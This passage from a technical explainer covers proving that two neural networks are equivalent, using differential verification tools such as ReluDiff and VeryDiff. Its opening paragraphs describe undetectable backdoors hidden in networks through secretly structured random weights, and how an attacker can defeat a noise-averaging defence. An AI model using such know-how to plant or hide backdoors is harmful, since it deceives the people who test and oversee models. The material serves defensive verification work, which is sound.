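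They also construct backdoors that are white-box undetectable, but only for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer of random weights. The attacker draws these weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret. The proof for networks with cosine neurons assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The proof for networks whose neurons replace negative numbers with zero assumes that it is hard to find a sparse pattern hidden in random data. The paper leaves open whether such backdoors can survive the further training that practical networks usually receive.

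The theorem shows that an attacker can hide a change, but it doesn't show that real changes are usually hidden this well. The trojan in the face recognition network lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs, and quantization changes the labels of many low-margin inputs. Boundary inputs can help find changes like these, but a network that passes such a test may still have a backdoor.

An owner may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds random noise to several copies of an input and averages the network's answers. The method disables the backdoor if the noise is large compared with the attacker's change to the input, but an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses a larger change.

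### Proving a limit on the difference

If two files contain the same weights and the same software runs them on the same hardware, no further proof is needed. When the weights differ, differential verification can sometimes prove a limit on the difference between the outputs that holds for every input in a chosen region. It does this without sampling inputs, but it requires white-box access to both networks.

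Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, use the functions $2.1x$ and $2x$ as an example, where $x$ lies between −1 and 1. Analysed separately, the functions have ranges of −2.1 to 2.1 and −2 to 2. Subtracting one range from the other gives a possible difference of −4.1 to 4.1, because it ignores the fact that both functions receive the same $x$. The true difference is $0.1x$, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

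ReluDiff therefore follows the difference itself through both networks, one layer at a time. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the values that enter a layer in the two networks, and let $W_A$ and $W_B$ be that layer's weights. Then

$$W_A x_A - W_B x_B = W_A (x_A - x_B) + (W_A - W_B)\, x_B .$$

The first term on the right carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the difference that this layer's weights create. Any difference between the biases also adds to the total. If the next operation replaces negative numbers with zero, the new difference always lies between zero and the old one. For identical networks, every term is zero. ReluDiff proved in less than a second that a network was equivalent to itself, while ReluVal, a tool for analysing single networks, ran for several hours without finishing.

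The limit ReluDiff calculates can still be too loose, because it has to approximate when a neuron might be either on or off. ReluDiff then tests some concrete inputs, in case the networks differ by more than the allowed amount on one of them. If they don't, it splits the region in two and analyses each half. It splits along the input variable that it estimates has the most influence on the difference between the networks. The result is a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer.

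Paulsen and colleagues compared 49 networks with versions whose weights they had shortened from 32 to 16 bits. Their tool, ReluDiff, proved 745 of 842 properties, with a limit of 30 minutes each. The largest network had four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and classified handwritten digits. When every pixel could change by up to 3 of 255 brightness levels, ReluDiff proved the property for the regions around 22 of 100 test images and took about 39 hours in total. For a network with two layers of 512 neurons, it succeeded for all 100 images in 78 seconds.

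### Which kind of equivalence?

For a digit network, ReluDiff shows that the score of one chosen class differs by less than 1 between the two networks. This doesn't prove that the labels match, because the scores of the other classes may have changed more. Even if no score changes by more than 1, the earlier margin rule guarantees the same label only where the original network's margin is greater than 2.

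Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, distinguish three guarantees, all of which their tool VeryDiff can check:

- **Similar scores:** every class's score differs by less than a set limit. The literature calls this epsilon equivalence, but here epsilon limits the change in the output, not in the pixels.
- **The same label:** both networks choose the same class for every input in the region. This is Top-1 equivalence.
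- **The same label when confident:** the labels match wherever the original network's highest probability is at least a chosen threshold.

The table shows results for each guarantee. The digit networks in the VeryDiff tests had 21% or 51% of their weights pruned and were then trained further.

| Guarantee | Tool | Largest network in the test | Proved | Disproved | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
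| Similar score for one class | ReluDiff | 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | 22 of 100 | 0 | 30 minutes |
| Similar scores for all classes | VeryDiff | 3 layers of 1,024 neurons | 484 of 3,200 | 310 | 2 minutes |
| Same label | VeryDiff | 3 layers of 1,024 neurons | 1,433 of 2,400 | 152 | 2 minutes |
| Same label when confident | VeryDiff | 2 layers of 80 neurons | 77 of 1,600 | 1,427 | 10 minutes |

The success rates aren't directly comparable, because the problems and time limits differed. The digit tests covered only small regions around test images, where either every pixel could change slightly or a few could change freely.

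Tracking the difference between the two networks greatly helped VeryDiff prove that their scores were similar. Without it, the tool proved only 106 of the 3,200 problems. Tracking did not help VeryDiff prove that the networks gave the same label. The tool proved 1,433 of those problems without it, which is the figure in the table, and 1,401 with it.

Suppose VeryDiff has proved that no class's score can rise by more than 0.2 relative to another's between the original network and the second one. By the margin rule, both networks give the same label wherever the original network's margin is greater than 0.2. But a region that contains part of the decision boundary includes inputs with margins down to zero, where a gain of 0.2 could change the label. Any limit above zero leaves some inputs like these, so it can't prove that the labels agree across the whole region.

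The confidence-based guarantee avoids this problem by leaving out inputs near the original network's boundary. If the top probability is at least $q$, the margin is at least

$$\ln\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right),$$

which is 2.2 for a threshold of 90%. To prove that the labels match, it is enough to show that no class gains 2.2 or more on the leading one. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs with smaller margins, so a tester could use boundary inputs to examine those separately.

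Teuber and colleagues tested this guarantee on small networks that classify particle jets from CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The regions extended up to three standard deviations for each input, making them much larger than those around the digit images. VeryDiff found a counterexample in 1,427 of 1,600 problems, so the pruned networks usually differed somewhere even where the originals were confident. Some of these counterexamples may be combinations of measurements that no real collision would produce, so they don't show that the differences matter in practice.

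### How far proofs can reach

The largest digit network in the VeryDiff tests has about 2.9 million weights, while the language models used to test B3IT had up to 9 billion parameters. Faster computers alone may not close this gap. Teuber and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks always give the same label is coNP-complete, and earlier work had shown the same for deciding whether their scores are always similar. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can answer every such question in time that grows only polynomially with the networks' size.

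A related problem is to prove that one network responds similarly to any two nearby inputs. In 2026, researchers were still testing methods for doing this on small networks. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their method on networks for aircraft advice, digits, small photographs and traffic signs. The method can end without an answer.

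Other methods give weaker guarantees. *SimCert* (2026) provides a probabilistic certificate that a compressed network behaves like the original. *T3C* (2026) bounds the change in the logits by adding up the effects of compressing each layer, but the bound uses estimated factors and covers only a fixed set of inputs. A tester who already has an input can find the exact change by running both networks on it.

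Even a completed proof may not describe the deployed program exactly. Teuber and colleagues note that the available equivalence tools, including their own, do not rigorously account for the rounding that occurs when a computer runs the network. Tools that analyse the program with its rounding can handle much less. In tests reported in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the share of problems they solved fell to single-digit percentages for whole networks.

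A proof also applies only to the two files that the tester analysed, so it doesn't cover the answers of a remote service that runs a different file. If the tool runs out of time, the tester has no guarantee. For a network with a signature backdoor, a correct tool can never prove equivalence over a region that contains a valid signature, but it may fail to find the counterexample.
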